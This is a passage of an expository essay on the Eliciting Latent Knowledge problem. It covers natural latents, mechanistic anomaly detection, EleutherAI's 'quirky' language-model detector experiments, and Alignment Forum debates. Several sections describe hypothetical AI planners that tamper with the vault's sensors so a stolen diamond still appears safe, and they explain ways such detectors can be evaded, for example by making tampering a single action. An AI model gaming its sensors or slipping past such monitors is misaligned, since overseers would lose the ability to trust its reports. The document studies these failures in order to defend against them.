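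Agreement between reporters is good evidence only if the reporters are varied enough, and the designer can't easily tell whether they are. It would help to know when all reasonable translations must agree. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for one kind of concept. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that she can translate from his terms into hers.

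Wentworth and Lorell call a latent L natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. L satisfies mediation if X1 and X2 are independent given L, meaning that L accounts for everything that one reveals about the other. It satisfies redundancy if either X1 or X2 alone is enough to work out L. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

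Their main theorem is that any latent M that satisfies mediation determines any latent R that satisfies redundancy. X1 and X2 each reveal R, so R is information they share. M accounts for everything they share, so it determines R. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines hers. If both are natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

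Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents satisfying mediation, only natural latents are guaranteed a translation. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X2. He can likewise use X2. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that she can work out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

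A diamond's orientation shows how this might apply to unclear questions. In a single crystal, the direction of the lattice can be read from any chunk, and given the stone's orientation, position and temperature, the small vibrations in distant chunks are roughly independent. The orientation is therefore close to a natural latent. After a machine grinds the stone, the grains point in different directions, so no single orientation can be read from each of them. The question "Which way is the diamond facing?" then no longer has an answer, and orientation no longer meets the condition that made it translatable.

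The match is weaker for the question "Is this the same diamond?" Agreement on everything about a rebuilt stone's present state may still leave the question open. No observation of the stone would settle it, because the doubt is about what the words cover. The theorem shows when one agent's variable is a function of another's, but it doesn't establish whether a human word refers to a single variable.

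Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by e1 bits and redundancy by e2, then

uncertainty about R once M is known ≤ e1 + 2 · e2

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches almost always give the same result unless the coin is nearly fair. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so e1 is zero, and e2 is about 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

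That figure is an average over everything that might happen. For a yes-or-no variable, an average of 0.12 bits could mean that the answer is completely uncertain in 12 percent of cases and certain in the rest. A future with a probability of one in a million adds at most a millionth of a bit, so the translation could fail there entirely with almost no effect on the average. A strong planner may choose such a future, and the theorem would not cover it.

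Empirical findings give some reason to expect shared concepts in ordinary conditions. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks represent concepts that people recognise, and that different modern networks largely converge on common ones. They suggest that natural latents may be among the concepts on which different minds converge. This convergence could help a designer who compares reporters, but networks that arrive at the same representations may also make the same mistakes.

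The designer can check the two conditions without looking inside the predictor if X1 and X2 are sensor readings. Suppose the vault has a camera and a set of scales. People use their own understanding to work out what each reading implies about the diamond, and check whether the two always agree and whether the diamond's presence accounts for the connection between them. Then they get the predictor's forecasts of both sensors under a new plan. If the forecasts are that the camera will show a diamond and the scales will read zero, the test gives no answer.

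Agreement between the sensors is much weaker evidence. A natural latent over sensor readings is redundant, meaning that anyone could work it out from one sensor alone, so it contains nothing that someone who sees the readings would miss. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answer about it. A fake with the right weight and appearance would pass both sensors. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same things, but people can't predict what a plan they don't understand will do.

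To catch the fake, the designer could use two parts of the stone itself, instead of two sensor readings, as X1 and X2. Glass and diamond would then differ in both parts, whatever the camera showed. But someone would first have to find those parts of the stone in the predictor's state, which is much of the translator's work.

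## Checking whether the predicted scene has its usual causes

The owner of the vault could also ask what caused the scene in a forecast. A diamond normally appears on camera because it was there yesterday, nobody has touched it, and a working camera records the light it reflects. If a diamond appears in the forecast for these reasons, the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a clear answer, which is yes. If it appears for some other reason, the owner can refuse the plan without deciding what the thing on the pedestal is.

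### A clear past and an unclear kind

Christiano and colleagues imagine asking an AI system for a strawberry on a plate, which the system then makes from scratch. "Is that really a strawberry?" has no clear answer, because people have never had to say which arrangements of atoms count as one. But the answer to "Did it grow on a strawberry plant?" is clearly no. People may not understand how the system made the fruit, so the best explanation available may be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond human understanding happened. Christiano and colleagues would accept either explanation, since either would let people know that the strawberry didn't come about in the usual way.

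The AI system might make a plant first and pick the strawberry from that. To check whether the plant is a strawberry plant, people can ask whether it grew from the seed of another one, then ask the same about each earlier plant. For an ordinary strawberry, the answer is yes each time until they reach a plant that was alive before the AI system did anything strange, which nobody doubts was a strawberry plant.

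In a second example, someone sits on a chair at 7:05 in the evening and asks a minute later whether it is still the same chair. A predictor might represent only physical fields that change constantly, with nothing in them that stays the same. The reporter should still say yes, because "it is the same chair" is how people explain why it looks the same at 7:06. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, it looks the same because that person chose a good match. If someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time within that minute, people could argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would be clearly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

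Questions about the past have borderline cases too. Somebody may have tightened a screw in the chair, and a gardener may have grown the strawberry plant from a few cells in a laboratory. A one-sided test can reject these cases, as long as it accepts enough of the clear ones.

Asking about the past still requires translation. To say whether a fruit grew on a plant, a reporter has to identify what represents plants and growth in the predictor's state. This may be easier than finding the exact limits of "strawberry", since a rough idea of an ordinary plant is enough. But a human simulator would say that the assembled strawberry came from a plant, because anyone who saw it on a plate would assume so. Asking whether the object grew on a plant is clearer than asking whether it is a strawberry, but the owner has no more reason to trust the answer.

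The check also detects only departures from an explanation that people already have. Christiano and colleagues describe a man called Bob whose brain contains tiny machines. When Alice asks him for a random number, the machines make him say 7. People would put that down to chance, and a reporter that does the same makes no mistake by the standard of narrow elicitation. If she asks for the capital of France and a machine that has replaced part of his brain produces "Paris", a reporter that says he answered from what he learned at school is wrong. A plan could therefore change Bob greatly through events that people regard as random. For instance, he might watch a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, devote his life to making paperclips.

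Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing futures in such cases. Before seeing an advertisement, Bob has no strong preference among the many he might see, and in almost all of those futures he does not care about paperclips. The one in which he does is therefore suspect, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. They call this a best guess and point out that an unusual outcome can also be the healthy one. For example, if most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, staying sane by breathing normal air would be the unusual outcome.

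### Comparing reasons without understanding them

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed a way to check for usual causes without asking a reporter anything. He has noted that it is close to the strawberry example. The method starts from the fact that, to forecast a visible diamond, the predictor has to get millions of pixels right, make the views from several cameras agree, and keep the diamond looking the same over time. Something in its computation must produce this very specific pattern. A simple predictor might have built-in objects that stay where they are unless something moves them. A detailed one might track light as it reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms.

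The method has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the predictor forecasts a visible diamond and the diamond really is safe.
2. Search for an explanation of why the predictor's computation produces a visible diamond in those cases.
3. When a new plan's forecast shows a diamond, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. Refuse the plan if it does not.

Suppose the explanation rests on the stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber made the fake to match, so the explanation doesn't apply. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the check. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here there was a huge disturbance and somebody arranged for the result to look unchanged. A diamond that machines had taken apart and rebuilt would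 fail for the same reason, and nobody would have to decide whether it was the same diamond.

The slow exchange of atoms is harder to detect. Replacing one atom disturbs the crystal only slightly and leaves the rest in place, so an explanation in terms of stable arrangements might cover every step of the exchange. Whether the method detects the exchange would depend on how detailed the explanation is.

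Unlike the list of Game of Life patterns, this method doesn't look for unfamiliar states, since an unfamiliar forecast may come about in the usual way and a familiar one may not. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk about the Center's work, Neyman (2023) gives two reasons why looking for unusual internal values isn't enough. First, a simple search treats all differences between states as equally important, though some affect the forecast far more than others. Second, the sign of trouble may be a combination, such as the product of three internal values that each look normal alone. The Center hopes to find the features that explain the model's good performance on the trusted cases, and to look for anomalies only in those features.

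People choose the trusted cases and specify what a visible diamond looks like, and a program does the rest. Nobody has to read the explanation or put it into words, so it can use whatever strange concepts the predictor has. The method therefore avoids the third premise of the circular argument, that using the predictor's record means translating it.

The method also needs things that nobody has yet, starting with a definition of "explanation". Proofs would be too much to expect for a large network, so the Alignment Research Center is trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and open to revision. It considers Redwood Research's causal scrubbing a possible alternative. Even with a definition, someone would have to find explanations for large models, which the Center thought might well be impossible. The trusted cases must also be free of successful tampering, because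 if the explanation covered such tampering, the method would accept more of it.

In 2022 the Center put about a third of its research into defining explanations and another third into using them to detect anomalies. According to a former researcher there, in 2025 it still had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem. Much of the theoretical work assumed an easier setting, in which a slow but trusted model defines correct behaviour and a fast method only has to detect departures from it.

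### Which parts of an explanation to trust

A real predictor will have many reasons to forecast a visible diamond, and a complete explanation may include bad ones. Even if no trusted case contains tampering, the predictor may give it some small probability in those cases. The Center's answer is to test the new forecast against many partial explanations. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reasons never overlap, that reason k accounts for a share p_k of the visible diamonds in the trusted cases, and that the designer is confident that bad reasons account for at most a share ε. A set S of reasons is then plausibly good if

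sum of p_k over S ≥ 1 − ε

A forecast passes the test only if every plausibly good set accounts for it. The table applies the test to invented shares, with ε set to 0.1 percent.

| Why the diamond is visible | Share of trusted cases | Share explained without this reason | Verdict on a new case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | Approves |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.96% | 90.04% | Approves |
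| A rare type of lock stops the thief | 0.03% | 99.97% | Refuses |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Refuses |

The test has no information about which reasons are bad. It rejects any reason that it could leave out and still explain 99.9 percent of the trusted cases. The lock is a false alarm because it looks like tampering when judged by frequency alone. The Center describes an extreme version, in which ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common ways for an object to stay where it is. The test could leave out any one of them, so it would reject ordinary cases. The Center thinks this kind of error is manageable, either by making ε smaller or by having the system choose plans whose reasons occur in roughly the usual proportions.

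The designer also has to limit how finely an explanation can be divided into parts. If a partial explanation could leave out any individual case, some plausibly good one would always leave out the new case, and the test would reject every case. The same problem arises when a collection of reporters contains every network that fits the known cases.

Christiano also posted the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, as paulfchristiano (2022). Ramana Kumar objected there that one explanation could cover both safe and stolen diamonds. The explanation describes the predictor's computation, which may contain its own version of "objects stay where they are". That version could match the human one in every trusted case but differ from it in a new one. The same circuits would then produce the visible diamond, and the prediction would pass the test even though the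 diamond was gone. Vikrant Varma, another commenter, added that a clever robber might look for such a case.

Christiano replied that an explanation covering both kinds of case does no harm as long as another plausibly good one covers only the trusted cases, because a forecast passes the test only if every such explanation accounts for it. He asked for a concrete example of what would be happening in the vault and which circuit would handle both that event and an undisturbed diamond. He couldn't construct one and tentatively believed that none exists.

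Kumar then complained that nobody could refute the approach. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and he thought the first condition ruled out the second. Christiano answered that the definition, the search for explanations and the control of false alarms could each fail, and that people could also look for two mechanisms that are intuitively different but that no explanation separates. This is a fair reply, but neither of them can produce a decisive case as long as "explanation" has no settled definition.

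Kumar's worry seems more serious for unclear questions than for theft, because a predictor has less need to track whether a diamond is the original one than whether someone has stolen it. If the predictor uses the same mechanism for the owner's original atoms and for identical new ones, no method that compares mechanisms can distinguish the two cases.

### Can different causes always be told apart?

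Even if two causes use different mechanisms in the predictor, it may take too much computation to work out which one is at work. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the danger with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and computing the remainder when a^n is divided by n. The number passes if

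a^n mod n = a

Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

Suppose people know only the Fermat test and use it as their definition of "prime". They ask an AI system for a large prime with some further property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. The system may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner searching for actions that lead to forecasts of a safe diamond may return tampering if that is the easier way to get them.

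Mathematicians have since found better tests that identify Carmichael numbers as composite, so the two mechanisms in this case can be told apart. Christiano knew of no pair that can't be. But the better tests appeared only in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test, so a learning process might find the weak test and never find a strong one. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to exclude tampering.

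If that principle is false, rewarding a reporter for honest answers won't work either, because no reward can teach it to make a distinction that no efficient procedure makes. A person studying the network's internals would face the same limit. The Center would then have to rely on some other feature of tampering, for example by making sensors so hard to fool that guarding the diamond is easier than fooling them.

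### Experiments with "quirky" language models

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have tested simpler, related methods. They trained language models to answer a question correctly if the prompt names Alice and by an unreliable rule of thumb if it names Bob. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so a model can reach the same answer in two ways. A detector trained only on Alice's cases has to flag Bob's. The researchers measure success by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen Bob case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

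In the first version of the experiment, from 2023, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could succeed by detecting that the name in the prompt was not Alice. In a later research update, EleutherAI replaced the two names with a range of names for each character and kept the names in the test cases out of the detector's training. On the language model Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC was 0.87 for detectors given only trusted cases beforehand, and 0.94 for those also given the unlabelled test cases as a group.

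In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared Mistral 7B with a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to judging the sentiment of a text. They trained many detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of Alice's names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each character. Some detectors measured how far the model's internal values for a case lay from the average of the trusted cases, allowing for how much those cases varied. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, which is closer to an explanation.

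No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best average for detectors that saw only trusted cases was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. For detectors that also saw the unlabelled test cases, it was 0.94 and 0.79. With a suitable detector, results on arithmetic were nearly perfect for both models. But on questions about city populations, the best result was 0.99 on Mistral and only 0.58 on Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues couldn't say whether detection gets harder as models improve, since they had only two to compare.

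Detectors also worked when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer, which is encouraging for a test that has to spot unusual causes behind a normal scene. The strongest detector on Mistral scored 0.93 in those cases and 0.96 when the answers differed, so it was detecting more than wrong answers.

The anomaly scores are still far less accurate than a planner requires. Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.85, a designer who wanted to miss only 1 in 1,000 abnormal cases would have to refuse about 95 percent of the normal ones. An AUROC of 0.94 would lower that share to about 81 percent. Adding detectors would not help much if they make the same mistakes, and the results of several detectors were closely correlated across tasks (0.97 and 0.99).

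Harmless novelty may have caused some of the errors. In a set of science questions, the researchers had unintentionally made more than 99 percent of the right answers "true" in the easy cases and more than 99 percent "false" in the hard ones. The best result on that set was 0.64, on Mistral. However, the population questions had a similar shift, and Mistral's detectors still worked well on them.

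The choice of what to measure also mattered on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where EleutherAI found that distance from the trusted average scored 0.57 and a method based on each component's contribution to the answer scored 0.93. Averaged over all the tasks, though, the contribution method did no better, and combining the two kinds of detector brought no clear improvement. In a side experiment on images altered to fool a classifier, distance from the average scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier and no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

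None of these detectors searches for an explanation in the Center's sense. The experiments mostly test the kind of outlier detection that Neyman considered inadequate, so their results neither refute nor confirm the Center's method. The experiments also include no unclear questions, because every question in the tasks has a right answer regardless of who is answering.

### Harmless plans that look suspicious

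A planner is useful because it can find defences that people would not have thought of, but a new defence is an unusual cause. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, it stays visible in them because it was left alone. When the system then stops a thief in a new way, the diamond is visible for a different reason, and the test may flag the plan as if it were tampering. The Center acknowledged this problem from the start. In 2025, a former researcher there gave an example in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, the system shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. He expected false alarms to be common and thought that a robber using a slightly different drill might cause one.

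Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, thought such cases typical of what people want from AI. For example, a cure for a cancer that is now incurable cannot work for the normal reason, because no cure has worked before. paulfchristiano replied that the owner of such a system should want the patient to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. This means separating the causes of the patient's health, which may be new, from the path from health to the camera, which must be the usual one.

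The Alignment Research Center sketched how a second sensor might help to make this distinction. The vault has a camera, and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody comes, or if the system fights off a thief, both sensors give their readings because the diamond is safe on the plate. If a thief fools the camera and the plate separately, the nearest common cause of the readings is further back, in the thief's decision. The test could therefore look for the nearest common cause of both readings and ignore any earlier causes. The Center set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

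Its researchers have also discussed a test that relies on tampering being fragile. The test removes some of a plan's actions and uses the predictor to find what the sensors would then show. If the plan really protects the diamond, leaving out half of it may let the thief escape with the diamond, and every camera will show an empty pedestal. If the plan instead feeds each camera a false picture, leaving out half of it may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. The test would reject any plan that gives contradictory pictures when some of its actions are missing.

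This repair also has gaps. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, so the test would need an efficient way to search them. A planner could also make the tampering a single action, such as hiring a team that tampers with all the cameras. The deception then happens completely or not at all, so no contradiction appears. The test can also wrongly flag an honest plan if the thief does the tampering. When the system protects every camera against him, removing half of its actions leaves half the cameras exposed, which produces a contradiction.

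Both repairs would probably also approve the rebuilt diamond, which is a further problem for a determinacy test. Once machines have rebuilt the stone, it reflects light into the camera and presses on the plate, so the nearest common cause of both readings is a diamond on the plate, as it is after a clever defence. Removing half of the rebuilding leaves a half-finished stone, and both sensors would show that. The strict version of the test rejects the rebuilt diamond because it rejects any unusual cause. A version that allows new causes in order to accept new defences also allows the causes that made the question unclear. To separate the two, the designer would have to say which events matter to whether it is the same diamond, and the test was meant partly to avoid that.

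### How far an anomaly is a sign of an unclear question

Unusual causes and unclear questions often occur together, because people's words fit the situations in which they learned them, but each also occurs without the other.

| | The question has a clear answer | The question has no clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual causes | Nobody touches the diamond. "Is it in the vault?" | Shipwrights replace a ship's worn planks over many years until none of the originals is left. "Is it the same ship?" |
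| Unusual causes | A new kind of defence stops a thief before he reaches the diamond. "Is it in the vault?" | An AI system assembles a strawberry from atoms. "Is it a strawberry?" |

A strict test for usual causes passes the futures in the top row and refuses those in the bottom row. It is right about the untouched diamond and the assembled strawberry. It gives a false alarm on the new defence, so the owner loses a good plan, and a false clearance on the ship. Christiano and colleagues point out that an old ship keeps its looks for an ordinary reason, since repairers choose parts that resemble the old ones. They don't much mind whether it counts as the same ship, as long as the reporter gets that reason right, but an owner who has asked about the ship itself may mind.

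A strict test would also needlessly reject the question "Is it red?" about the assembled strawberry. The Center's method avoids some of these false alarms because it explains one particular regularity, such as a visible diamond, so events that don't affect that regularity need not raise an alarm.

False clearances like the ship may be easier to handle than those caused by a strange future. People already know that their words are imprecise in such cases, and can label examples for a reporter that has "no clear answer" among its replies. They can also reword the question to avoid the doubt, such as by asking whether any of the original planks remain. But if every plan with unusual causes is rejected, the planner will search harder among plans with usual ones, and small ordinary changes can add up. It could send the diamond to a reputable jeweller every year to have a little more cut away.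 No single visit would be strange, but after enough of them the owner might no longer call the stone the same diamond.

Whether the test catches recutting depends on the trusted cases. If they include visits to the jeweller, recutting counts as a usual cause and the test allows it. If they don't, the test may reject even a harmless polish. Someone has to decide beforehand to include dusting and polishing among the trusted cases and to exclude recutting, and nothing in the predictor's computation settles that choice.

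## Whether the test must know what people value

Whether a recut diamond is still the same diamond depends partly on what the owner wants it for. A museum that shows the stone for its history may not mind losing a third of it, but an investor would. If unclear questions are generally like this, a determinacy test would have to know what people value to find where a concept stops giving clear answers. That would make the test circular in a second way, separate from the problem of reading the predictor's internal state, because its designers hoped to avoid teaching a machine what people value.

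Asking the reporter only factual questions avoids the need for the test to know what people value. People hear the answers and use their own values to choose among the futures, so the known cases contain labels for "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but none for "Is this a good plan?" *Implications of automated ontology identification* (February 2022), the post that defined conservative and helpful reporters, argues that such factual labels cannot be enough once a future becomes strange.

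The argument begins with how people revise concepts. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. They did this for legal and practical reasons, but whether a given pilot had a licence was a plain fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended their categories in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. People revised the boundaries of species in much the same way after the discovery of genetics and natural selection.

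The writers conclude that a reporter faces a dilemma. If it extends "diamond" to a situation unlike any that people have seen, it decides for them what the word covers, and it can only decide well if it knows their goals. If it declines to extend the word, it has to recognise the situations in which people would want to revise the concept. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so the writers think the reporter needs to understand those goals in this case too. Factual labels don't seem to contain that information, and the writers ask where else it could come from.

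### Enlarging the known cases round by round

A designer might hope for a reporter that goes a little beyond the known cases and then stops. The writers have a semi-formal argument that a reporter with a safety guarantee cannot be so modest. Fix a question and let C be the set of situations in which it has a yes-or-no answer. Let E0 be the known cases. Suppose there is a method that takes a predictor and correctly labelled known cases, and always returns a conservative and helpful reporter. The designer can then proceed as follows:

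1. Train a predictor and use the labels from E0 to find a reporter. Let A1 be the set of situations that it approves.
2. Every "yes" in A1 is correct, because the reporter is conservative. Add these situations to the known cases: E1 = E0 ∪ A1.
3. Train a new predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and use the labels from E1 to find a second reporter.
4. Keep going, and approve any situation that at least one of the reporters approves.

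Each round adds at least one situation, because the reporters are helpful, and adds no mistakes. The process can stop only at a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. The argument is that this set must be all of C, since otherwise the designer could run another round and enlarge it. A finite list of easy labels would then lead to an oracle that answers the question correctly in every situation in C.

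The argument assumes that the designer can always find another useful predictor. A predictor is useful here if some simple function of its internal values is a conservative and helpful test. This condition is meant to be fair to the method, because a reporter would find nothing inside a predictor that was only a giant lookup table. "Simple" is left undefined. A strict definition makes the function easier to find but useful predictors rarer, while a loose definition makes useful predictors more common but the function harder to find.

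As stated, the assumption fails only when the known cases already fill C. This is slightly too strong, because once every remaining case is a "no", there is no correct "yes" left to add. If we allow for this, the fixed point approves every "yes" in C and refuses everything else, so we still get the oracle.

A commenter traced the surprising result to this assumption, which requires either that information appears from nowhere or that the known cases and the training set-up already contain everything needed to answer all of C. The writers find it hard to believe that learning would reach a point where no prediction task added even one new case. But one new case per round may not be enough, as another commenter showed with the writers' example of deciding whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. Suppose the known cases are simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter can handle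 a longer essay that ends in a blank space by deleting the blank and classifying the rest. The first round adds essays of 100,001 characters that end in one blank, the second adds essays of 100,002 characters that end in two, and so on. Every round is conservative and helpful, yet none reaches an essay with 100,001 characters of actual text.

The writers accepted this and suggested a stronger guarantee, under which each round answers some fixed share of the remaining cases. With a share of 10 percent, 44 rounds would leave less than 1 percent of C unanswered. This demands much more of a method than answering one extra case, and a designer who doubts that any method can do it doesn't need to account for an oracle.

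Errors are also a problem. Suppose that a vault has 20 actuators, each either on or off, so there are about a million possible plans. Half of them are safe, and people already know whether 20 of the plans are safe. If each round adds one plan and is wrong once in 1,024 times, the designer should expect about 512 wrong labels by the end. The commenter who proposed this example put the chance of no wrong labels at about 1 in 10^223. With 500 actuators, there would be more rounds than operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. The writers agreed that expecting perfect accuracy is unreasonable, but they didn't think the running time mattered, because an oracle that is possible in principle would be strange enough.

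Several commenters objected more generally that repetition cannot create information. Someone who has already drawn every conclusion the labels support learns nothing by adding those conclusions to the labels. The writers agreed, and explained that they offer the procedure as a reason to doubt that anybody can have the guarantees that make it possible, not as a way to build a reporter. They added that the rounds could be steps in a long calculation that extracts what the labels implied all along. The argument then depends on how much the labels imply, and the writers have no proof that it is too little. They call their work early-stage, say that they found no formal inconsistency, and allow that either half of their argument may be mistaken.

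### A reporter that goes a little further and stops

The unanimity test, which approves a future only if every candidate reporter answers "yes", shows that a method can extend the known cases by a limited amount. Suppose that a plan replaces some percentage of the diamond's atoms, that people have labelled 0, 1 and 2 percent "yes", and that the designer allows only three candidates, which answer "yes" up to 5, 10 and 20 percent. All three approve everything up to 5 percent, so the test extends the approved range from 2 to 5 percent. If the designer adds those approvals to the known cases and repeats the test, it approves the same plans, because every candidate already agreed with the new labels and none is eliminated.

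This holds for any fixed collection of candidates. The writers suspected that reporters with a safety guarantee generalise either not at all or a lot, but this one generalises from 2 to 5 percent and stops there, without any outside limit on how far it may go. To go further, the designer has to change the collection, for instance by training a new predictor on new sensors. Part of the information that the writers couldn't find in the labels is in the collection. For example, if the strictest threshold in the collection were 40 percent, the same labels would lead to approvals up to 40 percent, some of them wrong.

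A cautious person could build a collection that stops in the right place for diamonds without a theory of human values, by reading down a list of percentages and deleting every threshold that makes them uneasy. This uses their values, but only on a question about diamonds, and they can do it before any strange future turns up.

Graded confidence is another way to decide when to stop. A commenter suggested that a learner could treat its own conclusions as less certain than the original labels, so that its confidence falls with each round. Suppose each round's labels are right 99.9 percent of the time if the previous round's labels were right. The newest labels are about 99.0 percent reliable after ten rounds and about 98.9 percent after eleven, so an owner who demands 99 percent stops after ten. A commenter who had rejected the repeated rounds approved of this answer. The 99 percent threshold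 still reflects the owner's values, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be, but the owner can supply it directly. However, the confidence figures must be right for unfamiliar futures, which is as hard to check as the answers themselves.

### Leaving the unclear cases out

Another commenter thought that the formal argument and the conclusion were about different situations. In the formal argument, C contains only situations in which the question has a clear answer, so it excludes diamond dust. In the conclusion, the writers worry that the oracle will answer in situations where the meaning of "the vault" depends on unstated facts and on what people care about. Adding those situations to C makes the assumption that there is always another useful predictor much stronger, because it must then cover all the larger sets that include them. That would be a reason to doubt the assumption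 rather than to be surprised by what follows from it. This reading fits the purpose of ELK, which ARC describes as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly.

The commenter is right that the fixed point gives no reason to think a reporter must settle questions about dust. But this does little to help the owner of a vault, because the planner doesn't confine itself to C, and the owner still needs a determinacy test to recognise when a forecast is outside C.

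The commenter who proposed an "ambiguous" answer for rebuilt diamonds made a stronger reply, that a true answer need not exist in every case. A reporter would be good enough if it recognised the easy cases, solved some hard but unambiguous ones, and answered "ambiguous" to the rest. If people want a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano, the planner can look for one where that is beyond doubt, without anyone having to label every arrangement of molecules as a person or not a person.

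Suppose we run the writers' procedure on this version, taking "conservative" in the stricter sense that also forbids a "yes" where there is no clear answer. If the designer can always find another useful predictor while any clear "yes" remains, the fixed point contains every clear "yes" and nothing else. The procedure doesn't extend any concept, so half of the writers' dilemma disappears. But it has found the exact edge of the clear cases, and the writers think that knowing when to stop requires an understanding of people's goals. A planner needs much less than the exact edge, since a one-sided test may stop early.

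Noticing that a concept doesn't clearly fit a case also takes less knowledge than repairing the concept. The organisers of the paragliding event needed their goals to decide how to treat the visiting pilot, but not to notice that the case was odd, because every other pilot presumably had both a licence and experience, or neither. A commenter who made this point suggested that a system could refuse to judge whenever one is present without the other.

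The same commenter saw a difficulty with this if the unlicensed beginners at the event all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, because those names would then also go together with lacking a licence. A licensed expert called Sarah would have one property without the other, and a system that treated all such mismatches alike would refuse to judge her. The system needs some prior leaning towards licences and experience over first names. This leaning need not amount to knowledge of anyone's values, since a learner might regard some properties as more natural because they are simpler or more useful for prediction. Natural latents, the variables that different minds can translate into one another, are one attempt to identify those properties.

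As evidence of this leaning, the commenter pointed to image generators that produce new faces and hardly ever anything else. Another commenter replied that making a face is easier than judging whether a picture shows one. When a model scores pictures by their probability, visual noise accounts for most of the score a picture loses, so a smooth picture of something quite different can score very well. A planner that searches for high scores would tend to find such pictures.

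### The mirrored dog

When a commenter suggested that the known cases might be enough to show a reporter when to stop, the writers replied with an example in which a robot plans to operate on a pet dog and turn the whole animal into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality, and the mirrored dog would starve because its body couldn't use the forms found in food on Earth. An owner who asked "Will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" would find this out beforehand. An owner who had never heard of chirality would ask only whether the dog will be healthy, and even an autopsy after its death would show them normal organs.

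The writers then imagine mirroring the diamond in its vault. Nobody would mind, and the diamond is still there. They say this is because mirroring doesn't change the qualities people value in a diamond. Moving or turning the dog is harmless too, so a system can't treat every geometric change as dangerous. It would have to know that mirroring matters for a dog but not for a diamond, which the writers think requires knowing what people value about each. A designer could forbid mirroring outright, but then some other change would raise the same problem.

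The contrast depends partly on the word "healthy". *Ontology identification*, an article about matching an agent's model of the world to the goals people give it, uses the example of an agent built to make diamonds, because a crisp definition of "diamond" would spare the designers from having to convey complex values. Nobody has a crisp definition of health, and there are at least three views of the mirrored dog. The first is that the dog is healthy and the owner asked the wrong question, since people don't call a healthy fish ill just because it is on a beach and about to die. The second is that a dog that cannot digest any food is plainly not healthy, so a reporter that calls it healthy is wrong about a clear case. The third is that the concept of health doesn't settle the matter, and only on this view is it a determinacy test's job to refuse. The commenter who was debating with the writers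 took the third view, and the comparisons below assume it too. A one-sided test should refuse the plan on either the second or the third view.

Geometry also explains more of the contrast between the mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond than the paper says. Diamond's crystal structure is its own mirror image, so a mirrored diamond differs from a rotated one only in its cut and the position of its flaws. Rotation cannot turn a left-handed molecule in the dog into a right-handed one. A test could pass a future only if every small piece of the object matches, after some rotation, a small piece of a known object. It would reject the mirrored dog and pass the mirrored diamond, apart perhaps from its flaws, without any information about what people value.

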